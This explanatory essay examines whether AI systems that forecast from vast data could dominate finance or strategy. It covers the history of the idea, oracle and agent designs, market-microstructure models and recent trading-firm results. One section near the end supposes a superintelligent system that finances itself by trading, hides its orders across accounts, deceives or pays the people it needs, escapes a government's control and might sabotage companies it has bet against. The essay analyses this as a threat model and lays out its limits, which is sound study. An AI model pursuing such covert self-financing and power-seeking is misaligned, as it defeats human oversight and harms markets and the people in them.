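# Whether AI systems that analyse vast data could dominate finance and strategy

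## The worry and the terms needed to follow it

Governments, banks and investment funds have long paid for forecasts. Since the middle of the twentieth century, some writers have worried about a machine that forecasts much better than people do. The machine would not need weapons, money or legal authority of its own, because the people who have them would act on its forecasts if these were good enough. Power over markets and governments would then pass to whoever controlled the forecasts, or perhaps to the machine itself. Today the worry is about artificial intelligence (AI), especially systems that analyse more data than any team of analysts could read.

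Suppose a company runs a system that analyses harvest reports, shipping records and satellite images, and does nothing except answer questions. An investment fund asks it how likely a wheat shortage is within six months. The answer is 80 per cent, and the fund buys wheat. A ministry of agriculture asks the same question, gets the same answer, and starts filling the state's granaries and restricting exports. The price of wheat climbs, and a neighbouring government takes notice. Much of this resulted from the system's forecast, although the system made no trades or policy decisions itself.

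The fund and the ministry had what economists call an informational advantage, meaning they knew or inferred something that mattered to a decision earlier or better than others did. People disagree about how much such an advantage is worth and who ends up holding it.

### A machine that governs by prediction

The idea is almost as old as the electronic computer. In October 1948 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics*, a study of control and communication in animals and machines. About nine weeks later the newspaper *Le Monde* ran a review by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and theologian interested in logic. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, counts the review among the first reactions to the book outside specialist circles. Wiener had taken his title from the Greek word for a steersman. According to Triclot, he did not know that the physicist André-Marie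 Ampère had used the French form in 1834 for the science of government.

Dubarle described the new computers as machines for gathering and processing information that could produce decisions as well as knowledge. His evidence, which was modest, came from the gun-aiming devices of the day. They used an aircraft's type and its course so far to compute where it would most probably be a moment later, allowing for the pilot's knowledge that he was being shot at. A machine could therefore already predict, within limits, what a person reacting to danger would do. Dubarle suggested that a larger machine might collect figures on production and the market, add the average psychology of human beings, and work out the most probable course of events. The French text, reprinted in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), lists economic phenomena first among the things people might manage this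 way. The English version that Wiener later printed drops them from that list and keeps only public opinion.

Dubarle then described a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing. He used the mathematician John von Neumann's theory of games to treat politics as a game with many players and incomplete rules. A state with the machine would be the best-informed player at every level. It would not have to use violence, because any other player would have to choose between immediate ruin and co-operating with its plan.

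He also saw two obstacles, the volume of data and, more seriously, the instability of predictions. People respond to results, so the rules of the game change during play. His example was the Gallup poll, which had just picked the wrong winner in the American presidential election. As far as he could judge, predictions would be stable only if most players stayed ignorant enough for a skilled player to exploit, or if people had enough goodwill to leave their decisions to a privileged few.

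Wiener quoted the passage at length and answered it in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book for general readers first published in 1950 and later revised. He feared that some people would use the machine "to increase their control over the rest of the human race". He did not fear that the machine itself would rule, because it was far too crude to act with a purpose of its own. He had both political and military uses in mind. Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories had suggested that a chess-playing machine might be the first step towards one that evaluates military situations and finds the best move, and Wiener thought the danger was imminent.

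### Oracles, agents and trading programs

The system in the wheat example is now called an oracle. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss AI risk, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They were looking for a way to control a machine more intelligent than people, and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but could still be dangerous.

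Bostrom counts even a pocket calculator as an oracle in a narrow field in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), according to the chapter summary by Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 15*. He compares the oracle with the "genie", which carries out a command and then waits for the next, and the "sovereign", which acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be long-range. He also warns that people might misuse an oracle that works exactly as its makers intended, which is close to Wiener's fear.

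People hand over more of a decision when they ask an AI system what to do than when they ask it what will happen. Writing on LessWrong distinguishes a predictor, which assigns probabilities to future data, from an advisor, which answers what one ought to do. The fund's question about wheat calls for a predictor, while a minister who asks whether to ban exports wants an advisor.

An agent chooses actions and carries them out. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026), which uses "oracle" more loosely, calls a system agentic if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it pursues a goal by itself, splitting the goal into steps, checking partial results and deciding when to stop. The second is that it has access to an environment, such as files, databases and tools, which it can explore and change. Many systems now in use meet both conditions, but the user still sees only an answer,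 so it is hard for the user to tell whether the system is an oracle.

Some researchers doubt that question-answering systems can be sharply separated from agents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that a question-answering machine in a persistent world is already an agent, though its actions are text and its reach is narrower. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) draws the line inside the system, between a component that only predicts and a separate program around it that runs the searches and database lookups under explicit rules.

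Algorithmic trading is trading in which a program places the orders, whether or not it learns. A fixed rule that sells when a price falls by 5 per cent counts. AI trading is the narrower case in which the program learns its strategy from data or reasons about it. Neither kind of program is an oracle, because its orders commit money and can move the price that everyone else sees, without anyone having to be persuaded first. A decision-support system is software that gathers, ranks or interprets information for a person who formally decides. A reader who commented on Grace's summary classed automated trading systems as sovereigns and decision-support systems as oracles, which seems right.

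The two worries still have a common source, because a trading program can also profit from inferring something before others do. It is easy to turn a forecasting system into an agent. If the fund connects the wheat forecasts to a program that buys whenever the probability passes 70 per cent, the combined system is an agent, even though the forecasting part has not changed.

### Three claims about who gains power

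The claim that AI could dominate finance or strategy may mean that the AI's owner, a supplier, or the system itself would dominate. Evidence for one of these claims may be irrelevant to the others.

The first case is an owner who keeps the system's answers private. The company with the wheat system might trade on them, or a state might build such a system for its own use. Dubarle's best-informed player is an owner in this sense, and so is anyone who uses the machine as Wiener feared. To support the claim, one would have to show that the owner's forecasts are better than those of rival analysts and those already reflected in prices, that a gain remains after the cost of acting on them at scale, and that it lasts long enough to build up before competitors catch on. For a state, the equivalent of profit is a better decision that an opponent cannot soon match. A high place in a forecasting contest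 would only begin to support the claim.

The company might instead sell the same forecasts to everybody, including the fund, its competitors and both governments. If these customers built their work around the forecasts and could not easily leave, the company would have power over them without trading any wheat, even if its forecasts were not much better than the alternatives. It could raise its fees, cut a customer off, or change the model and so shift thousands of decisions at once, perhaps without meaning to. Trading profits are poor evidence of this kind of power. Better evidence would be how many funds and agencies depend on the same model, how long they would need to replace it, and whether their decisions in fact move together.

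The claim about the system itself is that its answers steer events in a direction that neither its owner nor its supplier chose. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI" as a safer design, acknowledges that an oracle's answers affect the world because its users act on them. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) goes further and treats this influence as an oracle's purpose, since people consult one in order to be influenced by what they learn.

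The weak form of this claim is only that answers change outcomes, as when a self-fulfilling forecast comes true because people act on it. Researchers could test this by comparing otherwise similar cases in which people did and did not see the answer. The strong form is that the system selects its answers for their effects. Establishing this would require more evidence, such as evidence that training rewarded answers for their effects and that the answers change when no one can act on them.

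### How a market price forms

On many exchanges, buyers post bids, the most they will pay for a given quantity, and sellers post offers, the least they will accept. A trade occurs when a bid meets an offer, and the price reported in the news is usually that of the latest trade. Because people bid according to what they expect, the price already reflects much of what they know. A trader who predicts a shortage makes no money from the prediction if everyone else has already bought on the same expectation.

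Many of the standing orders come from market makers, firms that stand ready to both buy and sell, and earn the gap between their two prices. A market maker might bid €199.90 for a tonne of wheat and offer it at €200.10. If a farmer sells to the firm and a miller buys from it, the firm keeps 20 cents a tonne. But it can lose money to a customer who knows more than it does. If the fund buys at €200.10 and the price then goes to €202, the market maker has sold €1.90 too cheaply. It cannot tell the fund from the miller, so it protects itself by widening the gap and by raising its prices after a run of purchases. The economist Albert Kyle modelled these price rises mathematically in 1985.

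Suppose the offers stand as follows.

| Price per tonne | Tonnes on offer |
|---|---|
| €200.10 | 100 |
| €200.40 | 300 |
| €201.00 | 600 |

A miller who wants 100 tonnes pays €200.10 a tonne. The fund wants 1,000 tonnes, so it has to take everything on the list and pays €200,730, an average of €200.73 a tonne. The extra 63 cents a tonne is price impact, which is how far a trader's own orders move the price against them. Liquidity is the ease with which people can trade an asset in quantity without moving its price. If 5,000 tonnes had been on offer at €200.10, the market would have been more liquid and the fund would have paid the same price per tonne as the miller.

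If the forecast implies a fair value of €202 and the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer is €200, the fund's edge is €2, or 1 per cent. Edge is the return a trader expects from a better forecast, before trading costs. On an order of 1,000 tonnes, those costs take 73 cents of the €2. On a much larger order, they would take all of it. A strategy's capacity is the amount of money it can handle before that happens.

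### How a program learns by trial

Many of the trading programs that worry economists learn by reinforcement learning, training in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that brought a reward. Imagine one that acts as a market maker and can quote either a narrow gap or a wide one. It keeps an estimate of what each choice earns, both zero at the start. After each round it moves the estimate for the choice it made part of the way towards the result:

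new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

Here α, the learning rate, is a small number such as 0.1. If the wide gap earns €10, its estimate goes from 0 to 1. If it earns €10 again, the estimate goes to 1.9, and so on towards 10. The program usually picks the choice with the higher estimate. Now and then it picks at random, because otherwise it might keep picking the choice that earns less.

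Actions also have later consequences. A wide gap may earn more today and drive customers away tomorrow. A common method, Q-learning, deals with this by adding to the immediate reward an estimate of what the best choice in the next situation will bring:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q(s, a) is the estimated worth of action *a* in situation *s*, *r* is the reward, *s*′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ that the program can take in *s*′. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count.

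The designer chooses the reward and the available actions, but may not foresee which strategy the program will learn. Wiener noticed this problem in chess, and wrote in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that a learning machine could turn without notice into a machine for some other task unless its builders fixed the rules of the game as constraints. He added that a poor choice of opponents could more or less ruin the machine. A trading program's opponents are other traders, many of which are also programs.

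### How to score a forecast

One outcome rarely proves a probability right or wrong, so forecasters need a score that they can average over many questions. The usual one for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

(p − o)²

The forecast probability is *p*, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. (Some writers add up the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every figure.)

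The system that gave a wheat shortage an 80 per cent chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the shortage comes and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. If the shortage came, and the system also gave 30 per cent to a rail strike that did not happen (0.09), 90 per cent to a rise in interest rates that did (0.01) and 60 per cent to a change of government that did not (0.36), its average score over the four forecasts is 0.125. Someone who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25.

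The score rewards honest forecasts. If a forecaster believes the true probability is *q* but reports *p*, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

The score also depends on how hard the questions are. If shortages come one year in ten, a person who says 10 per cent every year will average 0.09 without knowing anything about any particular year, so forecasters can be compared fairly only on the same questions. The score is also the same, 0.04, whether the system foresaw a shortage or the fund and the ministry caused it by buying. Nor does a good score mean that a forecast will make money. If traders already put the chance of a shortage at 80 per cent, the same forecast from the system scores just as well but gives the fund no reason to buy.

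## How better prediction becomes profit, and what limits it

The amount an owner can gain by keeping a system's answers private depends on how far the owner's orders move prices. Economists and physicists have studied this effect using models of idealised markets and records of real orders. The two approaches point to rather different rewards for a much better forecaster.

### What one informed trader can earn

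Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, built the standard model of informed trading. One informed trader knows exactly what a share will be worth at the end of the day. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to that value, as a pension fund does when it sells shares to pay pensions. Market makers see the net total of all orders, but not who sent them, and set a price at which they trade that amount themselves. Kyle had an insider in mind, but the mathematics is the same for a fund that worked out the value from satellite images.

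Let v be the share's final value. Everyone knows its average, p₀, and its standard deviation, σᵥ, which measures how far it typically strays from the average. The noise traders' combined order, u, averages zero and has a standard deviation of σᵤ shares. Both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and neither depends on the other. If the informed trader orders x shares, the market makers see only x + u. Kyle looked for a price that rises in proportion to that total:

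p = p₀ + λ(x + u)

The number λ is the amount by which one extra share of net buying raises the price. Noise orders cancel out on average, so the informed trader expects a profit of

(v − p₀ − λx) x

A bigger order earns the gap on more shares, but it also raises the price of all of them. The profit is largest at

x = (v − p₀) / 2λ

An order of this size moves the expected price halfway from p₀ to the true value. Buying twice as much would move it all the way and leave no profit.

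The market makers compete with one another, so the price settles at their best estimate of v given the total order, and they break even on average. For normal distributions, this makes λ equal to the covariance of v with the total order, divided by the variance of the total order. If β stands for 1/2λ, the number of shares the trader orders per dollar of gap, then

λ = βσᵥ² / (β²σᵥ² + σᵤ²)

Only one positive pair of values satisfies both conditions:

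λ = σᵥ / 2σᵤ and β = σᵤ / σᵥ

With the best order, the informed trader expects to make (v − p₀)² / 4λ. Since (v − p₀)² averages σᵥ², the expected profit before the trader learns v is σᵥ² / 4λ, or

½ σᵥσᵤ

Suppose the share starts at $50, its value has a standard deviation of $2, and noise orders have a standard deviation of 100,000 shares. Then every 1,000 shares of net buying raise the price by one cent, and the informed trader orders 50,000 shares for each dollar of gap between the true value and $50. If the true value is $53, the trader buys 150,000 shares at an expected $51.50 and makes $225,000. The gap is usually smaller, and the average profit over all possible values is $100,000, half the product of the two standard deviations.

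The informed trader's $100,000 profit comes from the noise traders, because the market makers only break even. The noise traders' orders also hide the informed trader's. If noise trading doubles, the informed trader can double its order without moving the price any further, and its profit doubles too. Without noise traders, every order would come from someone who knew more than the market makers, and the informed trader would earn nothing.

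Kyle's trader already forecasts perfectly, so $100,000 is the most that any intelligence could expect to earn from this share in one round of trading. *Noise and Competition in Strategic Oligopoly* (Dridi and Germain, 2000) shows that when a lone trader's forecast contains errors, the profit is proportional to the square root of the fraction of the variation in value that the forecast explains. The gain still available therefore depends on how poor today's forecasts are. A forecast that explains half the variation earns about $70,700, so perfecting it adds only 41 per cent. A forecast that explains 1 per cent earns $10,000, so perfecting it would multiply the profit by ten.

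To profit fully from predicting a share's value, an AI system would also need to know something about the other people in the market. In Kyle's model, the informed trader knows how much noise trading to expect. *Competition and collusion among strategic traders who face uncertainty* (Banerjee and Malikov, 2025) assumes instead that the market maker knows this and the informed traders are unsure. In its formula for two informed traders who pool their forecasts and act as one, expected profit falls by about a third if the variance of noise orders is equally likely to be 90 per cent above or below its average.

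### What happens when rivals know the same thing

Now let several traders know the true value and trade without co-operating. Each of them takes account of what its own buying does to its own price and ignores what it does to everyone else's. Together they buy more than a lone trader would, the price moves closer to the true value, and less profit remains. Dridi and Germain give the combined profit of N such traders as σᵥσᵤ√N / (N + 1). With the same $2 and 100,000 shares:

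| Equally informed traders | Combined expected profit | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | $94,300 | $47,100 |
| 10 | $57,500 | $5,750 |
| 100 | $19,800 | $198 |

The tenth firm to build an equally good system would therefore earn less than 6 per cent of what the first earned alone. The early rows probably overstate profits, since they allow only one round of trading. When Kyle let trading continue through the day, his lone trader revealed its information gradually, and the price reflected all of it by the close. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, put several equally informed traders into a similar market. The traders competed to act on their information, so the price reflected most of it very quickly. As the time between rounds approached zero, the price reflected all of it immediately.

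High-frequency trading firms have competed in a similar way on speed. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) surveys work by Budish and colleagues on this competition. When public news makes the quotes on an exchange out of date, the fastest firm can trade at the old price before anyone withdraws it. Slower firms lose to faster ones, so they all pay for faster equipment and the advantage largely disappears.

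Rivals do less damage when they make different mistakes. In Dridi and Germain's model, ten traders whose forecasts contain independent errors, each as variable as the share's value itself, together earn about $68,800. That is more than ten perfect forecasters earn. Each of them trades more cautiously and cannot work out exactly what the others will do. By the same reasoning, ten funds that bought identical forecasts from one supplier would give away more of their profit than ten funds with separate and slightly worse systems. (This assumes that they compete. Dou, Goldstein and Ji used an extension of Kyle's model to study whether learning programs do.)

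### Why prices cannot contain everything

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) argues against the strict view that prices always reflect everything anyone knows. If competition pushed all information into prices, a fund could cancel its research, read the price and do just as well. Every fund would then stop paying for research, and prices would reveal nothing, which would make research profitable again. So if information costs money, prices can settle only where they reveal part of it.

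Their model has one risky asset. Anyone can learn part of its return by paying a cost c, and nobody can learn the rest. Traders who do not pay can still look at the price, but they cannot tell whether it is high because of good news or because few shares happen to be on offer. Traders go on buying the information until those who pay are no better off than those who do not. At that point, as long as some traders pay and others don't,

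1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here ρ² is the share of the learnable part that the price reveals, *a* measures how much traders dislike risk, *c* is the cost of information, and n is the variance of the learnable part divided by that of the unlearnable part. If *ac* is 0.05 and n is 1, the price reveals about 89 per cent. Halving *c* raises this to about 95 per cent.

AI that made analysis cheap for everyone would lower the cost of information (c) and perhaps also raise its precision (n). Prices would become more accurate, and the reward for being informed would shrink. Grossman and Stiglitz also found that there is little trade when information is very cheap or very precise. When it is cheap enough, everyone buys it and holds the same beliefs, so nobody has much reason to trade. When it is extremely precise, the price reveals almost all of it even though hardly anyone buys it. In either case,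 a fund with an excellent forecast for wheat would usually find that the price already reflected it.

If analysis instead becomes cheap for only one firm, its rivals still pay the old cost, so prices have to stay inaccurate enough for them to recover it. The firm profits from the same inaccuracy at almost no cost and keeps what its rivals spend on research. The model suggests only how things would start, because its traders are each too small to move the price. As the firm grows, its orders make prices more accurate, and some rivals stop paying for research because they can no longer recover the cost. The firm may eventually be in the same position as Kyle's lone trader, with its profit limited by the amount of noise trading.

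An AI company could grow rich selling forecasts even if buying them no longer helps a fund outperform other investors. In the model, traders who pay for information end up no better off than those who don't, because the cost cancels out the benefit. If that cost is a subscription to the AI company's forecasts, the company collects it.

### The square-root law

In Kyle's model an order four times as large moves the price four times as far. Real markets react differently to large orders. An investor who wants a great many shares normally splits the purchase into small pieces over several hours, and traders call the whole purchase a metaorder. On average, the price moves between the first piece and the last by about

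I = Yσ√(Q / V)

where Q is the size of the metaorder, V is the amount that everyone trades in a day, σ is the typical daily movement of the price, and Y is a number not far from 1. This is the square-root law of price impact. If a share typically moves 2 per cent a day and Y is 1, buying 1 per cent of the daily volume moves the price by 0.2 per cent. Buying 4 per cent of it moves the price by 0.4 per cent, so four times the order has only twice the impact.

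The best evidence comes from Sato and Kanazawa (2024), *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* They used records of every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019, with identifiers that let them follow each trading desk. They estimated the power of Q separately for each heavily traded stock in each of two periods, which gave 2,299 estimates. The average was 0.489, compared with 0.5 for an exact square root, and they could attribute almost all of the spread around it to limited data. Separate estimates for 1,293 active traders averaged 0.493.

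Results from other markets are similar, though less consistent. *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) cites earlier estimates of the power of about 0.5 for Madrid and 0.7 for London. In *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact in a U.S. Large-Cap Equity* (2026), a square root fitted 1,012 reconstructed orders in Apple shares far better than a straight line did, but this is a small sample from one company. Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues estimated a power of 0.48 in *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (2023), using about 190,000 futures metaorders from the investment firm Capital Fund Management.

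Researchers still disagree about why the square-root law holds, and the answer matters for a very good forecaster. If prices move because other traders infer that a buyer knows something, a buyer known to be right more often should face a larger reaction. Under the mechanical explanation, prices move simply because somebody has to supply the shares, so the quality of the buyer's forecast should make no difference. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) reports evidence from Tokyo for the mechanical explanation. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026) also lean towards it in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*. They object that several rival theories require market participants to work out which anonymous trades belong to the same buyer, and they doubt that this can be done well enough.

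The same authors stress that trading more slowly does little to reduce impact. Two metaorders of equal size have about the same impact even if one takes ten times as long. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021), however, restricts the law to orders that are neither very fast nor very slow and that make up a small enough share of volume. Bouchaud and colleagues put the usual range at up to about a tenth of daily volume. The futures orders that Hey and colleagues studied ranged from 0.01 to 10 per cent of daily volume and averaged about 0.1 per cent.

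### How much to trade on a better forecast

The law makes it possible to work out a strategy's capacity. Let E be the edge, as a fraction of the price, and measure Q and V in dollars. While the trader buys, the price climbs along the square-root curve, so the average piece of the order pays two thirds of the final movement. The expected profit is then

EQ − ⅔ Yσ Q√(Q / V)

Each further piece is worth buying as long as the price has moved by less than the edge. The best order is therefore the one whose final impact equals E:

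Q = V (E / Yσ)²

On average the trader has paid away two thirds of the edge and keeps one third, so the profit is

⅓ EQ = V E³ / 3(Yσ)²

Profit grows with the cube of the edge. If the edge doubles, it is worth trading four times as much, and the trader keeps twice as much on each dollar, so profit rises eightfold. This simple version ignores the gap between bid and offer and the fading of impact once the trader stops buying. Hey and colleagues allow for fading and still find, for a forecast about a distant event, that impact uses up two thirds of the edge and that the best order grows with the square of the edge.

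Suppose investors trade $1 billion of a company's shares each day, the share price typically moves 2 per cent a day, and Y is 1.

| Edge | Best order, as a share of daily volume | Best order | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1% | $10 million | $6,700 |
| 0.4% | 4% | $40 million | $53,300 |
| 0.6% | 9% | $90 million | $180,000 |
| 2.0% | 100% | $1 billion | $6.7 million |

The first three rows are a strong argument for taking forecasting ability seriously, because a firm with three times its rival's edge makes 27 times the profit from the same share. The last row is unreliable because it involves buying a whole day's volume, and the evidence covers only orders of up to a tenth of that. If the trader with the 2 per cent edge stops at a tenth, it makes about $1.6 million. Once orders are capped at that size, profit grows only linearly with the edge. With Y at 1, the trader reaches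 the cap when its edge is about a third of the share's typical daily movement.

The rule that profit grows with the cube of a trader's edge also assumes that the market treats a brilliant forecaster like anyone else. In Kyle's model, market makers know how good the informed trader is and raise λ, the price impact per unit traded, to match. Profit therefore grows only in proportion to the typical edge. With a fixed λ, it would grow with the square. The Tokyo results do not rule out such a reaction. They show that the square root holds for traders with very different strategies, but the multiplier Y could still be higher for some of them than for others. Nobody has been able to measure Y for a trader who is right far more often than everyone else. The cube rule therefore seems a fair guide for a fund that is somewhat better than its rivals and remains anonymous, but it is probably too generous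 for a fund whose skill is widely known.

A good forecaster can also lose all its gains by overestimating its edge. A trader that believes its edge is 50% larger than it is will place an order 2.25 times the best size, and at that size the price impact cancels the entire edge. Hey and colleagues found a similar danger in misjudging impact. Traders who think that impact grows more slowly with order size than it does, or that it fades faster, can turn an accurate forecast into a loss, while the opposite mistakes only reduce their profit. To earn the reward in the table, a system therefore needs to judge accurately how good its forecasts are, as well as forecast well.

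### Could a superintelligent system pay its own way?

People who worry about superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at almost everything, sometimes suggest that it could finance itself on the markets. It would start with a small amount of money that it had earned, borrowed or stolen, forecast prices better than anyone else, and reinvest its gains. It would then use the profits to buy computers, pay for political influence, and hire people who wouldn't have to know who employed them. It would not need a factory or weapons, because trading mostly consists of sending messages. An oracle could do this only if its owner connected it to a trading program.

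A trading system's profits stop growing with its account once each order reaches its most profitable size. An account of $100,000 that gained 1 per cent every trading day would hold about $1.2 million after one year and $2.3 billion after four, but that rate is only possible while the orders are small. A system that finds an edge of 0.2 per cent every day in each of 500 shares like the one in the table makes about $840 million a year, whether it has $10 billion or $100 billion. With an edge of 0.6 per cent, it makes about $23 billion a year. These sums are large, so limited capacity does not refute the argument, but it does mean that profits level off instead of compounding. The usual real-life comparison is the Medallion fund, which is famous for very high returns on a limited pool of money.

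Borrowing would speed up the early stages, at some risk. A forecast can be right about where a price will end up but wrong about how it gets there. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) gives the example of a bet that two prices will converge, which may be profitable on average but impossible to hold with borrowed money through a crisis. The lender wants its money back while the prices are still moving apart. A better forecaster would choose such bets more carefully, but it cannot foresee everything other people will do, and a single forced sale can end the compounding.

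The $23 billion would also have to come from somebody. Spread over everything traded in those 500 shares, it is a little under 2 cents for every $100. A pension fund might never notice that. Market makers would, and they could respond by quoting worse prices to everyone. In Kyle's model they pass the whole cost on to the noise traders. If the noise traders then trade less, the system's profit falls in the same proportion. A trader that won much more than this would be shrinking the market it fed on. (A system that made useful products or financed good companies would not face this limit, because it would be creating wealth as well as taking it. That is a different argument, and perhaps a better one.)

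Imitation seems to me the more serious obstacle if there are several advanced AI companies, but a much weaker one if there is a single leader.

Rivals with the same forecasts would cut the system's profit as steeply as the table of equally informed traders shows. They would not need to steal the forecasts, because each of the system's orders moves the price towards its estimate of the value, and rivals can train their own systems on the resulting prices. In Kyle's single-round model, the price reflects half of the system's private information once the trade is done. To keep its income, the system would have to keep finding things its rivals had missed.

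An AI system could probably hide from other traders fairly easily, because its orders would be mixed in with those of noise traders. Bouchaud and colleagues regard tracing anonymous trades back to one buyer as a formidable task. Hiding from the exchange is harder. Sato and Kanazawa could follow individual trading desks for years because the exchange's own records contained the identifiers. A broker also knows which of its clients keep winning. The system could spread its orders over many accounts and firms, but each one needs a name, a bank and usually a person to sign the forms. As its profits grew, it would have to deceive or pay more of these people.

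Even a rich system would have to turn its wealth into power. Money in an account is a claim that banks and courts choose to honour, and a frightened government could quickly freeze it. The money would legally belong to a person or company, and if that owner controlled it, the owner would have the power. The system itself would gain power only if it decided how to spend the money and nobody was able or willing to stop it. Trading profits would not be evidence that this had happened. A system might also escape several of these limits by causing the events it had bet on, for example by sabotaging a company whose shares it had sold short. However, a system that could do this would already have been dangerously powerful before it began trading.

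## What machine trading has shown so far

The evidence for the limits in the previous section comes from models and records of individual orders. Trading firms have also tested those limits with their own money for about forty years. A few of them have better data, faster machines and more mathematicians than almost anyone else in the market. If an informational advantage leads to dominance, their accounts should show it.

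### How much of the trading programs do

Programs do a large part of the trading on many exchanges, but how large depends on the definition used. The European Union's markets regulator, ESMA, uses a broad one in its February guidance for national supervisors (ESMA, 2026). According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, trading is algorithmic if a program sets any one feature of the order, even when a person intervenes, but not if the program only chooses where to send the order. A clerk at a pension fund who tells a program to spread a purchase over the afternoon is therefore doing algorithmic trading.

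High-frequency trading is a much narrower category than algorithmic trading. High-frequency firms send and cancel large numbers of orders over very fast connections, and usually hold what they buy only briefly. Published figures for the share of trading done by machines mix these definitions with others.

| Market and date | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| National Stock Exchange of India, shares, 2025 | over half of volume | trading by programs |
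| BSE, its older rival in Mumbai, 2025 | about 40% of volume | trading by programs |
| National Stock Exchange of India, shares, June 2026 | 33% of turnover | firms trading their own money, with or without a program |
| EU, 100 shares, May 2013 | 24% of value | firms that specialise in high-frequency trading |
| EU, the same shares and month | 43% of value | any firm that handles its orders in that share very fast |
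| United States, shares, 2010 | half or more of volume | high-frequency trading, in typical estimates |

The Indian figures for programs come from Moneycontrol's *Co-location-based HFTs, global trading firms lead to 4x jump*, which reports that their share quadrupled in a decade. *Algo Trading Now Makes Up 57% of Equity Cash* (2025), by the broker Angel One, gives 70 per cent for derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Angel One credits small investors for the rise, while Moneycontrol's experts point to professional firms and put small investors' use of programs in single digits. The 33 per cent figure comes from *Foreign Investors Dominate NSE Futures For Third Month As Cash Turnover Surges*, by another broker, Kotak Neo.

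The European figures are old, but they show how much estimates can depend on the definition used. Markets Media's *Esma Struggles to Define HFT* describes the data, which covered about 10.5 million trades and 456 million messages to exchanges in nine countries. WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders* explains that counting only specialist firms leaves out the investment banks that also trade fast. Counting orders instead of the value of trades raises the share again, to about three quarters, because fast firms cancel most of their orders. The American estimate comes from a 2010 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) paper on market structure.

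None of these figures measures AI trading, because they don't separate programs that learned their strategy from programs that follow fixed rules. They also make the firms involved look more powerful than they are. A market maker that buys ten million shares in a day and sells them all before the close accounts for a lot of trading but holds none of those shares at the end of the day.

### The firms that earn the most

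Revenue is a better guide to who has gained. Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026) gives revenue totals for banks and for specialist trading firms, compiled by the research firm Crisil Coalition Greenwich. Anirban Sen of Reuters reported figures for individual companies, which came from documents and from unnamed people who had seen the results.

| | Trading revenue in 2025 |
|---|---|
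| All banks | $260.7 billion |
| All non-bank trading firms | $114 billion |
| Jane Street | $39.6 billion |
| JPMorgan Chase | $35.8 billion |
| Hudson River Trading | $12.3 billion |
| Citadel Securities | $12.2 billion |

The specialist firms therefore took about 30 per cent of the combined total. They grew by 45 per cent in 2025, against 13 per cent for the banks. Jane Street, which has only 3,500 employees, earned more from trading than any bank on Wall Street. CzechCrunch's *Vydělávají víc než obří banky, přitom nemají šéfa* reports that almost a quarter of American trading in exchange-traded funds (funds whose shares trade like a company's) passes through the firm.

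These firms did even better in the first half of 2026. Jane Street's first-quarter revenue was $16.1 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss*. Hudson River's second-quarter revenue was $11.4 billion, almost as much as in all of 2025, and its net profit was $7.4 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility*. Hedgeweek's *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue* reports that the firm's second-quarter trading revenue was more than three times that of a year earlier.

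Only part of these sums can come from better prediction. Market making brought in $30.2 billion of the specialists' $114 billion in 2025. Most of the rest came from investing their own capital, including gains on shares they simply hold. Sen notes that Jane Street's profit rose partly because its stake in the AI company Anthropic became more valuable. The former analyst Rupak Ghose, in *Trading titans diverge as Jane Street's prop push pays off*, thinks that bets on the direction of prices explain why the firm pulled ahead of other market makers in the second quarter of 2025. Such bets may reflect excellent analysis or a willingness to take risks in a rising market, and one good year is not enough evidence to tell which.

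The size of the risks became clear in July 2026, when Jane Street lost roughly $15 billion in its first losing month for about a decade, according to *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026). Part of the loss came from its investment in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had bet heavily on AI companies. When those companies' shares fell, the fund's lenders demanded more collateral, and it had to sell much of its portfolio to the investment firm Citadel. Jane Street had also bet the wrong way on Asian shares. IBTimes UK reports that these fell gradually and that the firm's usual hedges failed to protect it. Jane Street had still made more than $40 billion in the year so far, but a smaller firm with the same forecasts and bets might have closed.

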